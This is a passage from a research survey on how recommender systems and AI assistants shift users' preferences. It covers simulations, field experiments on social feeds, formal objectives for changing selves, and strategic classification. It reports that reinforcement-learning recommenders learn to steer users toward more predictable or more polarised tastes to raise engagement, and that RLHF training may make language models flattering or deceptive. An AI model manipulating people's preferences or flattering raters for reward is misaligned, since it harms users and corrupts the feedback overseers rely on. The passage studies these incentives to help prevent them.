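To measure a departure, the method takes the videos the user chose and compares their value under her current preferences with their value under the safe ones. Subtracting these differences from engagement, with suitable weights, leaves a simple objective:

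$$\max_\pi \; \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t + x_t^\top u_0 + x_t^\top u_t^{\text{rnd}}\right]$$

Each choice $x_t$ therefore gets three scores, based on the user's current preferences, her initial preferences, and the preferences she would have had with random slates. Suppose one video scores 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and another scores 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6. A recommender that counts only engagement ranks the first video higher, while the penalised recommender ranks the second higher because its total is 2.0 rather than 1.1.

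Carroll and colleagues trained myopic recommenders and others that used reinforcement learning (RL) to plan ahead, each with and without the penalty. In these results, the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, and the scores use the users' true preferences:

| Score for the same choices | Myopic | RL | Myopic, penalised | RL, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
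| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, RL achieved the highest engagement, but a typical user's choices had slightly negative value when judged by her initial preferences. The myopic recommender shifted users' preferences in the same direction, though less strongly.

The RL policy gained engagement by moving users toward tastes at which their choices were less noisy. In the simulation, the precision β of a user's choices depends on her tastes, and is 1 at around 80° and 4 at around 270°. Suppose half the videos in a slate match her tastes exactly and have a value of 1 each, while the other half are the exact opposite and have a value of −1. At β = 1 she picks a matching video 88% of the time and gets an average value of 0.76. At β = 4 she almost always picks a matching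 video and gets an average of nearly 1.00. Engagement is higher even though the matching videos are worth no more to her.

Under random slates, most users' preferences would have drifted from 130° towards 80°, but the RL policy pushed them the other way, towards 270°. If a platform's users choose more predictably once they have narrow or extreme tastes, a policy that plans ahead has a similar incentive to move them towards such tastes. Carroll and colleagues deliberately built this incentive into the simulation, so the result doesn't show how common it is on real platforms.

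The penalty more than doubled the RL policy's summed score, from 6.33 to 16.05. But the penalised policy was trained to maximise that sum, so the gain mainly shows that training worked. Whether the users were better off depends on whether the sum measures their welfare. Engagement fell by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a commercial platform would probably consider it enormous.

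A real platform would not have access to users' true preferences or to simulated users it could experiment on freely. Carroll and colleagues therefore repeated the training inside the learned model of users. The penalised policy again did far better, with a true sum of 15.52 against 3.36 for the unpenalised policy. The learned model's estimates of these sums were 15.15 and 7.17. The estimates ranked the policies correctly, but the one for the harmful, unpenalised policy was more than twice the true sum. A platform could have used such estimates to choose the better policy, but might have made the wrong decision if it used them to judge whether a policy was harmful enough to reject.

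### A recommender that learns to polarise

Kasirzadeh and Evans study political opinions and call the problem user tampering. They say a recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. This definition compares two policies and does not require judging whether the user was harmed.

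In their simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each of the five users has a probability of clicking on each source. For the "strong left" user, the probability is 0.4 for the left-wing source and 0.1 for each of the other two. When the recommender shows her a right-wing article, she becomes more likely to click on left-wing articles later, up to a maximum probability of 0.75.

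Suppose each right-wing article raises her chance of clicking on a left-wing one by a tenth of its current value, a figure invented for this example. Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average. If the recommender showed seven right-wing articles first, they would get only 0.7 clicks but would raise that chance to its maximum, and the remaining 23 articles, all left-wing, would get 17.25. The recommender would gain about six clicks by first showing her articles she dislikes. With fewer than 13 recommendations in total, the same plan would lose clicks.

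The recommender learned a strategy like this for every user except the centrist. With the left-wing users, it mostly tested their reactions to left-wing and centrist articles in the first quarter of the session. In the second quarter, it mainly recommended right-wing articles, even though these got few clicks. It then exploited the stronger left-wing preferences that they had created.

Kasirzadeh and Evans wanted to know whether tampering increases clicks over time, so they used a simple form of Q-learning that provably converges to the best policy. The larger neural systems that platforms use have no such guarantee, so they could fail to learn tampering even where it would increase clicks. The result also depends on the assumption that opposing content polarises people. If it moderated them instead, showing right-wing articles to a left-wing user would reduce clicks now without increasing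 them later.

Experiments with people give mixed support for that assumption. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018), Bail, Argyle and colleagues paid Twitter users to spend a month following an account that reposted messages from the other political side. Republicans became substantially more conservative. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but their change was not statistically significant. In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2021), Ro'ee Levy offered Facebook users subscriptions to news outlets from the other side. Those who received the opposing news became less hostile to the other party, but he found no effect on their political opinions.

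### What experiments on people have found

Some of the clearest evidence from people concerns displayed ratings, which act as anchors by pulling later judgements towards them. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) asked users of the film site MovieLens to re-rate films, and showed some of them predictions that were deliberately too high or too low. The new ratings shifted towards the false predictions. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) found the same kind of effect when people rated a television programme immediately after watching it.

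A viewer could give a programme an extra star without enjoying it any more, so these ratings are weak evidence of a change in taste. But in 2018 the same researchers found that randomly assigned recommendations also affected how much people would pay for songs. The experiments measured immediate responses, so they can't show whether the effect lasts. Even a brief effect would contaminate a platform's data, because users' ratings would move towards the predictions they were shown and make those predictions look more accurate.

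Studies of music and podcasts provide evidence of slower changes in taste. In *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2024) gave 110 people daily recommendations of electronic music for 12 weeks. Most had not known or liked the genre much beforehand, and exposure to a diverse selection made them more open to it. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) describes a Spotify experiment in which personalised podcast recommendations raised podcast listening by 29% and made each person's listening 12% less diverse. Listening also changed in parts of the app that the experiment did not alter, which suggests that the recommendations affected what people looked for on their own.

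*Exploring the filter bubble* (2014) found that the films MovieLens recommended to its users became only slightly less varied over time. This narrowing was smaller for people who watched the recommended films than for those who ignored them. People chose whether to follow the recommendations, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

There is also experimental evidence of habit. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, paid people to reduce their social media use temporarily, and their use stayed lower after the payments stopped. A model with fixed preferences would predict an immediate return to the old level.

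The largest field experiments concern political attitudes, and several found no effect. During the 2020 US election, academic researchers and Meta altered the feeds of consenting users for three months. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) covers more than 20,000 users on each of Facebook and Instagram, some of whom got posts in chronological order instead of the usual ranking. Users with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms and saw different content, but their polarisation and political knowledge did not change significantly.

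Other parts of the project had similar results. Removing reshared posts from Facebook feeds greatly reduced the political news people saw and lowered their knowledge of the news, but had no significant effect on polarisation. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) showed roughly 23,000 people about a third less content from like-minded sources. They found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims.

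A video experiment outside Meta produced similar results. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a platform that resembled YouTube and varied the political slant of its recommendations for nearly 9,000 people. The recommendations had little effect on participants' policy views.

These null results count against any model in which a few weeks of altered recommendations strongly change most people's politics. They are weaker evidence about changes that happen slowly or soon after people start using a ranked feed, since Meta's users had already spent years with one. Critics have also pointed out that Meta took temporary emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the feed used for comparison differed somewhat from the usual one.

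*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on X (formerly Twitter) that did find changes. A browser extension moved hostile and antidemocratic posts up or down in the feeds of about 1,250 people. After ten days, people who saw more of these posts felt colder towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and those who saw fewer felt warmer by about the same amount. This doesn't contradict the Meta results, because the extension selected posts for their hostility, while the Meta experiments changed the order or source of posts.

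In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed became more engaged and moved towards conservative positions on some issues, such as the criminal investigations of Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Their party allegiance and their hostility to the other party did not change significantly. Switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had no comparable effect on opinions.

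This asymmetry suggests that removing an algorithm can be a poor test of what it did when people first encountered it. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off, so the activists' posts still appeared in the chronological feed. These follows, rather than changed preferences, may explain part of the asymmetry. A transition model that tracked only preferences would wrongly attribute all of the algorithm's lasting effect to changed preferences.

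## Whose preferences count when preferences change

Even if a platform could forecast exactly how every possible feed would change a user's preferences, it would still have to decide whether to serve her current preferences, her future ones, or some mixture. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food.

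If the assistant orders the food, it breaks its commitment to the earlier Alice, and if it refuses, it overrules the present one. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might instead soothe her worries about her health until she can enjoy fast food without guilt. Alice would then be truly satisfied, but the Alice who made the first request might be horrified.

### Dynamic-reward decision processes

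Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition rule T that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R that scores each step. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over a horizon of H steps. The reward function never changes, so there is only one way to score a step.

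Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, is

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle, \qquad (s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) \sim T(\cdot \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Here θ is the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates the system's actions. Each action can change both the world and θ. The function $R_\theta$ can score any step, including steps taken while she is in a different state. For example, someone on a diet can say today how she would rate an assistant that brings her cake on a day when she wants it.

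A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it earns the highest expected total reward when $R_\theta$ scores every step. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every θ that the person could reach.

In the main example, a system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob gives being shown them a score of −100, even for times when he would be a conspiracy theorist. Bob the conspiracy theorist gives it +100, even for times when he would not be one. The problem is normatively ambiguous because natural Bob wants the system never to show conspiracy theories, while Bob the conspiracy theorist wants it to show them at every step.

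Now suppose that each step counts as Bob rates it at the time, as it does when a platform counts engagement. The first conspiracy video costs 100, because natural Bob rates it, and each later one earns 100. Over H steps the total is

$$-100 + 100(H-1)$$

If doing nothing gives zero reward, influencing Bob gives the same total reward over two steps and a higher total over any longer horizon. Over ten steps, the total is 800. The best policy is therefore to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him that way, even though he objects at the start.

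There is no common scale for comparing natural Bob's scores with those of Bob the believer, so natural Bob can't settle the matter by giving a stronger score to show how much he minds. At −1,000, influence would not be worthwhile until the horizon exceeded 11 steps. But Bob the believer could then raise his own score, natural Bob could respond, and the contest would never end.

Carroll and colleagues point out that Bob's problem has the same mathematical structure as another case, which most people would judge differently. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which energises her. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. When energised, she scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100. Someone who wants the trainer to nudge Diana but the feed to leave Bob alone therefore can't get both results from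 a general rule based only on that structure.

An engineer could make θ part of the state and use an ordinary decision process with one reward function. That function would still have to score each step, and the obvious score, the current self's rating, is the one that harmed Bob. Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary decision process can represent any objective once someone has chosen it, but the proof doesn't help anyone choose one.

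### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, most of which sum the reward $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ over the steps and differ in which θ they use to score each step. Real-time reward uses the current state $\theta_t$, initial reward uses $\theta_0$, and final reward uses $\theta_H$, the person's final state.

The table shows how each objective would affect Bob and Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he won't pursue it unless his assistant motivates him, and he will dislike being a poet once he becomes one.

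| Objective | What it maximises | Bob | Derek | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step as he rates it at the time | Influences him | Leaves him alone | Rewards a shift to preferences that give higher scores |
| Final reward | All steps as his last self rates them | Influences him | Makes him a poet until the last step | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | All steps as his first self rates them | Keeps him as he started | Makes him a poet | Locks in old preferences, and can make later selves miserable |
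| Natural shifts reward | Each step as he would have rated it without the system | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Can't aim for better preferences than he would have had anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, if his preferences develop as they would without the system | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The next step as he rates it now | Keeps him as he is | Makes him a poet | Ignores later costs, and limits what the system can do |
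| Privileged reward | All steps as one chosen self rates them | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Someone has to choose the right self |
| ParetoUD | A policy that every possible self rates at least as highly as inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |

Maximising real-time reward can even mean influencing a person who would prefer to be left alone in every state. Suppose someone normally scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Influence puts her into a state in which she scores them at 25 and 20, so she still prefers to be left alone. Leaving her alone for ten steps gives a total reward of 50, while influencing her at every step except the last gives 185. Some people would accept this result if the scores measured happiness, but Carroll and colleagues assume that the scores come from people's feedback, so the higher ones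 may only mean that she has become a more generous rater.

Final reward gives a system even more reason to influence people. A system with a horizon of a single step already gains by converting Bob, because the converted Bob rates his own conversion at +100. In Derek's case, the best policy is to keep him writing poetry until the last step and then let him stop. His ambition returns, and his final self approves of all the years he disliked at the time.

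Optimising initial reward can keep a user's preferences from changing, although it looks safer because the system seems to gain nothing by shifting him to preferences that it doesn't count. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best policy under this objective is to keep him one, and to influence him back if he recovers by chance. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking him again every few months may not help, because he would keep giving the same answer. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that learned a client's preferences while he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought might keep encouraging those patterns when he could otherwise have begun to question them.

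Optimizing for a person's initial reward can also move them away from the preferences it is meant to satisfy. Derek initially wants to be a poet, so the system makes him one, and he then scores every step at −10. One can construct cases where the later self is arbitrarily unhappy.

Carroll and colleagues also describe a cooking game in which a robot helps a player who enjoys whatever he does often. Each dish needs three onions and one plate, and the player starts out enjoying only the plates. A robot that maximises real-time reward would block the plates until he takes up onions, because there are three times as many onions to enjoy. A robot that maximises initial reward would stop him from delivering any onions, even when delivering them would raise his score in the game. Both robots interfere with how his tastes develop, in opposite directions.

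Natural shifts reward resembles the "natural" part of the penalty in the previous section. It avoids lock-in when people would have changed by themselves, but Derek would stay ambitious without the system's influence, so the system still pushes him into a life he dislikes. Constrained real-time reward prevents this by forbidding any policy that makes preferences develop differently than they would under inaction. In most of the examples, that leaves inaction as the only option.

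Both objectives also require a definition of inaction, but a feed has to show something, so it has no obvious way to do nothing. Researchers have compared recommenders with chronological feeds, random recommendations and having no platform. Each comparison gives a different estimate of how much a recommender has influenced someone.

Privileged reward is reasonable if the designer knows which self to trust. Kleinberg and colleagues use this approach in their two-system model, where they evaluate a visit from the deliberate side's point of view. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) divides the user in a similar way, but in its model the impulsive side alone determines how long she stays. A more ambitious version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, in which a system would serve what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.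 Nobody can reach that state and report back, and Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that behaviour alone can't reveal what people would want in it. Even choosing the right self can cause problems, because serving that self may create a different one, as it does with Derek.

### Changes that every self accepts

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' attempt to allow some influence without deciding whose view is correct. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

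$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

where $EU_\theta$ is the expected total as θ scores it and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one self without being worse for another.

In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would prefer whichever career they took up, so the problem is normatively ambiguous, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying undecided is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career. This conclusion doesn't require a common scale for comparing preferences across versions of Taylor, because each version compares the options only by its own scores.

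The drawback of ParetoUD is that each possible self has a veto. Believing Bob objects to nothing when the system leaves him alone, but energised and tired Diana disagree about every nudge, so the trainer never gives one. Even selves that the person never becomes have a veto. Suppose a system could steer someone towards gambling apps or warn her off them. If the addicted gambler she might have become would object to the warning, ParetoUD forbids it, even if she would welcome it herself.

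### What existing training methods optimise

Developers rarely choose among these objectives explicitly, but their training methods often approximate one. For example, reinforcement learning rewards a recommender for clicks and viewing time as they occur, which approximates real-time reward.

Language models are harder to classify. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and developers train the language model to score well on it. The objective depends on what counts as a step and on when people give their ratings.

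| Training method | Closest objective |
|---|---|
| Recommender trained on total engagement over time | Real-time reward |
| Recommender trained on the next click | Myopic reward |
| RLHF, with each word or word fragment as a step | Final reward |
| RLHF, with each whole reply as a step | Myopic reward |
| Chatbot trained on the sum of ratings after each reply | Real-time reward |
| Chatbot trained on one rating at the end of a conversation | Final reward |
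| Reward model learned first, then used for training over long conversations | Initial reward |

In the third row, even a short reply can affect the rater's judgement, because she reads it before she scores it. Flattery, an authoritative tone or a convenient omission can raise the score in the same way that converting Bob does. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why training on human feedback can make language models flattering or deceptive.

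These comparisons assume that the system can infer the rater's cognitive state from the data, that people in the same state change in the same way, and that training covers all the relevant situations. These are strong assumptions, and if they fail, the reward model mixes the judgements of different people in different states. Training on it then resembles privileged reward, except that no one has chosen which self to privilege, and the resulting preferences may not belong to any real person.

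The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes one source of such mixtures. People's preferences can shift while they label many examples in a row, but reward modelling usually assumes that the labels are independent.

Developers can also change the raters to suit the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) considers how to get people to compare examples of behaviour in the way a training method assumes. One such assumption is that people prefer the example with the higher total reward. Another is that they prefer the one that falls less far short of the best possible behaviour. The aim is to change how people express their preferences, not what they want. If it works, the reward model fits the data better, but someone still has to check that what people want hasn't changed.

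### Shorter horizons as a remedy

A planner with a horizon of one or two steps would gain nothing by converting Bob. This suggests making systems myopic, and Carroll and colleagues identify two ways that can help. A system can't learn a form of influence that takes more steps than its horizon, and influence that fits within the horizon may not have time to make up for the reward lost in exerting it.

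They also prove a result about long horizons for a simple case with two sets of preferences, no randomness and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the user's long-run average real-time reward can be higher after the change than the best achievable without it, some horizon is long enough to make influence optimal.

But a short horizon can also hide the harms of influence. Clickbait gets a click but makes the user trust the feed less later, so only a recommender that optimizes over a longer horizon has an incentive to avoid it. This was one reason YouTube tried longer horizons.

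The relationship can reverse more than once. In one of Carroll and colleagues' constructed examples, doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step. Influence gives a reward of −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, down to negative values.

| Horizon | Influence | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 4 | 5 |
| 6 steps | 10 | 6 |
| 15 steps | 19 | 15 |
| 16 steps | 15 | 16 |

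Influence is the better policy only for horizons from 6 to 15 steps. An engineer who shortened the horizon from 20 steps to 10 as a precaution would create the incentive she was trying to remove. A real feed offers many kinds of influence at once, so a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait might also be long enough for the system to learn how to make people addicted.

It can be difficult to tell whether a system is myopic. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that change the data they will later receive. In one test, a learner trained only on immediate reward could do better in the long run by accepting less now. Adding an outer training loop, which compared several learners and copied the more successful ones, could make the learners give up immediate reward for later reward. A company that tests several recommenders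 and keeps the one with the highest monthly engagement runs a similar outer loop. The paper proposes moving learners between environments during training, so that a learner is less likely to benefit from changes it caused.

Routine retraining can have the same effect. In 2016, YouTube chose videos one at a time by predicting how long a user would keep watching in that session. The length of a session also depends on what the system recommends next, so this method is less myopic than it looks. After each retraining, the system predicts how long users will keep watching under the current policy, and choosing the video with the highest prediction improves on that policy.

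Carroll and colleagues show that repeating these two operations amounts to policy iteration, a standard method in reinforcement learning. If the predictions are accurate enough, the recommender converges to the policy that maximises viewing time over the whole session, rather than for each video separately. In practice, poor predictions, changing conditions and extra filtering rules may weaken the effect, and no one has measured by how much.

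Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, instead keep the long horizon and change which effects count towards the reward. A video can raise a recommender's reward directly, because the user likes it, or indirectly, because it changes what she will like later. Their method trains the recommender only on the direct effect, as if her preferences had developed without its influence. In Bob's case, natural Bob's preferences would determine the reward at every step, so the system would gain no reward by converting him.

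This removes the reward for changing preferences on purpose, but the system may still change them as a side effect. The method assumes that the protected part of the user's state is "stable", meaning unlikely to change much by accident. Carroll and colleagues note that Farquhar and colleagues' own simulated recommender doesn't appear to meet this condition, so they also count side effects as influence whenever the optimal policy makes preferences develop differently than they would if the system took no action.

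### Preferences about one's own preferences

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) objects that such methods treat every change caused by a system as suspect. Some people want a recommender to change their tastes. The listeners who became more open to electronic music because of recommendations may have welcomed the change, which a system that kept their tastes fixed would have prevented.

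Ashton and Franklin propose using meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, enjoys a film but wishes she didn't. People also have preferences about their future tastes, as when someone who dislikes mushrooms would like to like them so as not to miss out on mushroom dishes. And people care about how their tastes change. They generally welcome a change that comes from their own learning, but may reject the same change if someone else engineered it without their permission.

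A recommender could predict how an item would affect a user's preferences and ask for her consent before showing it. Film classification already does something similar by warning viewers about a film's content. The recommender could also show her the tastes it has inferred, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and let her say which ones she doesn't recognise or want.

Asking users for consent requires accurate forecasts of how their preferences will change, which the previous section showed are hard to make. Asking would also be awkward on a feed, where each video has a tiny effect and the change comes from hundreds of them. Consent to a direction, such as "more classical music, less politics", seems more practical than consent to each video.

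Meta-preferences would help to distinguish Bob's case from Diana's if tired Diana wanted to become energised and natural Bob did not want to become a conspiracy theorist. A DR-MDP can't represent these wants directly, because $R_\theta$ scores the system's actions and their results in the world, but not changes in θ. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending $R_\theta$ to score such changes. But each self would still have its own opinion of them, and Bob the conspiracy theorist may be glad that he changed.

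Ashton and Franklin argue that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. Passing a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants to eat, but not her wish to be healthy. A chronic illness might change even that wish. They concede that a recommender could shift a user's meta-preferences first and then change her preferences with her approval. They leave open how easy this would be.

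The economist David George argued in 2001 that people's second-order preferences, meaning their preferences about what to prefer, can still support judgements about welfare when their first-order preferences change, provided the two don't change together. A platform could test for this by asking users at intervals both what they like and what they would like to like. If someone comes to love gambling but still wishes she didn't, her second-order preference provides an independent check on the change. It provides no such check if it has changed along with her feelings about gambling.

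How a question is asked can also affect the answer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form preferences as they are asked about them. People view a medical treatment more favourably when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate, and they may express different preferences depending on whether they choose, rate or price the options. A platform that writes its own consent questions therefore has some control over whether users consent.

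Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. They propose judging a system by how it affects the way all four develop over time, instead of by how well it satisfies them at one moment. Among other things, they say people's values should remain coherent, grounded in good information and protected from manipulation, and people should endorse them on reflection. If the conspiracy theories are false, these conditions would rule out some of what happens to Bob. But they don't settle cases in which a well-informed person endorses one set of values before a change and another set afterwards.

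### Deciding for changing selves

Parfit discussed a case like Alice's in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian socialist will inherit large estates in several years and wants to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he later asks her to. When he is older and does ask, she has to decide whether to follow his earlier wishes or his current ones.

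Parfit examined two theories of what it is rational for a person to do. Under the present-aim theory, she should pursue what she cares about now. Carroll and colleagues compare this theory to initial reward. Under the self-interest theory, she should do whatever makes her life go best as a whole. The self-interest theory has no clear counterpart among the eight objectives, because none of them includes an independent standard of what is best. Parfit also doubted that people can evaluate their lives from no particular point in time.

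Later philosophers, including Edna Ullmann-Margalit and L. A. Paul, questioned whether a choice that changes the chooser can be rational, because the standards for judging it change too. Richard Pettigrew replied in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that a person can decide by taking a weighted average of her different selves' utilities.

If tired Diana has a weight of w and energised Diana has 1 − w, constant nudging has an average value of 100 − 200w per step, and leaving her alone has an average value of 110w − 100. Nudging is better unless tired Diana has more than about 65% of the weight. The weights can include a moral difference that the structure of the problem leaves out, so natural Bob could get 90% in his case while tired Diana gets 50% in hers.

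Someone still has to set the weights, and the result assumes that the selves' scores are comparable. Carroll and colleagues raise two further difficulties. If a person reconsiders the weights at every step, she may make plans and then abandon them. Her utilities may also already include concern for her other selves. Natural Bob's −100 presumably reflects what he thinks of being a happy conspiracy theorist, so a separate weight for that self could count the same concern twice.

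A simpler test comes from the debate over nudges, which are small changes in how an institution presents a choice. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off as they judge it themselves afterwards. By that standard, converting Bob is legitimate. Pettigrew objected in 2022 that the nudge may have manipulated the later judgement, and suggested requiring the person's approval both before and after the nudge. Bob's conversion fails Pettigrew's test because natural Bob objects.

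Carroll and colleagues describe unambiguous desirability as a generalisation of Pettigrew's test to long sequences of actions. It is stricter because it depends on the preferences of every self the person could become, not just the ones before and after. Pettigrew's test would allow the warning about gambling apps, provided the user approves of it at both times. But it would still stop the trainer from nudging tired Diana, so it doesn't remove the conflict between respecting her wishes and helping her.

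*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) addresses the problem in systems that learn from people's moral judgements, by looking at why those judgements change. When people's answers vary over time, the change may be legitimate, illegitimate or just noise. If people have thought more carefully about all the information, training should give their later answers more weight. If the answers vary at random, developers should use methods that tolerate noise. The answers alone may not show which has happened, so developers need to find out why people changed their minds. For Bob, that would mean asking whether he had weighed the evidence for the theories or had seen them so often that they came to feel familiar.

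## Users who respond strategically to the system

A user can also change her behaviour while her preferences stay the same, because she expects the system to react to what she does. For example, a borrower may close a credit card before she applies for a loan. Podimata (2025) calls the study of such behaviour incentive-aware machine learning. Much of its theory concerns systems that accept or reject people.

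### A lender and a cutoff

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe a game between a "Jury", which publishes a classifier f, and a "Contestant", who sees it and can change her features from x to x′ at a cost c(x, x′). If acceptance is worth g to her, she chooses

$$x' = \arg\max_{z}\,\big[\,g\,f(z) - c(x,z)\,\big]$$

where f is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. She therefore changes her features only if that gets her accepted and costs less than g. The Jury anticipates this and picks the classifier that will make the most correct decisions about people's original features. As in the security games, the system leads and the person follows.

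Suppose credit scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and applicants repay if their true score is at least 50. A loan is worth $1,000 to an applicant, and each point she adds to her score costs her $100 without making her any more likely to repay. Anyone less than 10 points below the lender's cutoff will then raise her score to meet it.

| Lender's rule | Wrong decisions | Who pays to raise their score | Average cost per applicant |
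|---|---|---|---|
| Accept from 50 | 10% | People who won't repay | $50 |
| Accept from 60 | None | People who will repay | $50 |
| Chance of acceptance rises from 0 at 45 to 1 at 55 | 2.5% | Nobody | $0 |

With a cutoff of 60, the lender makes no mistakes, because only applicants with a true score of 50 or more can afford to reach it. But qualified applicants with true scores below 60 must spend money to be accepted. One with a true score of 51 spends $900 to get a loan worth $1,000 to her. In 2019, Smitha Milli and colleagues used the term "social burden" for the least that a qualified person must spend to be accepted. If some applicants must pay $200 a point, they can afford only five points, so the lender wrongly rejects those with true scores from 50 to just under 55.

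The rule in the last row accepts applicants at random, with a probability that depends on their score. Each extra point raises that probability by at most 10 percentage points, which is worth $100, so nobody gains by paying for it. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) shows that a designer who cares about both accuracy and the money that qualified people spend may need a random rule like this. The rule is hard to sustain because once applicants stop raising their scores, the lender would make fewer mistakes with a plain cutoff at 50, and switching to that cutoff would lead applicants to raise their scores again.

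The lender in this example knows exactly who will repay, but Hardt and colleagues prove that for a natural class of cost functions, a designer who knows only the costs and has labelled examples of unaltered features can get close to the best possible result. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that without such restrictions, finding even a locally optimal classifier is PLS-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of search problems that have no known efficient solution.

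Applicants can also respond by becoming better borrowers, for example by paying off debts. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who choose between real improvement and deception, and studies how a firm's rule can encourage improvement. The formula above doesn't distinguish improvement from deception, because it includes only the cost of a change and its effect on the decision.

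### When repeated retraining settles

Many systems aren't designed to account for these responses in advance. Their engineers just retrain them on new data from people who have already adapted to the previous version. Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced a general theory of this process in 2020. They called it performative prediction, meaning prediction that changes what it predicts.

For example, a navigation app predicts how long a road will take to drive, and drivers avoid the road if the prediction is high. Suppose the actual time in minutes is 40 − 0.5θ, where θ is the prediction. If the app predicts 20 minutes, the trip takes 30. After retraining, it predicts 30, and the trip takes 25. Further retraining gives predictions of 25, 27.5 and 26.25, and they settle near 26.7, where the prediction is correct. If drivers react more strongly, so that the time is 40 − 1.2θ, each error is 20%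 larger than the last and the predictions never settle.

In general, let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, and let ℓ be the loss that training minimises. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it produces, and performatively optimal if no other model would do better on the data that the other model would produce:

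$$\theta_{S} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{S})}\,\ell(z;\theta), \qquad \theta_{O} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{m}{L}$$

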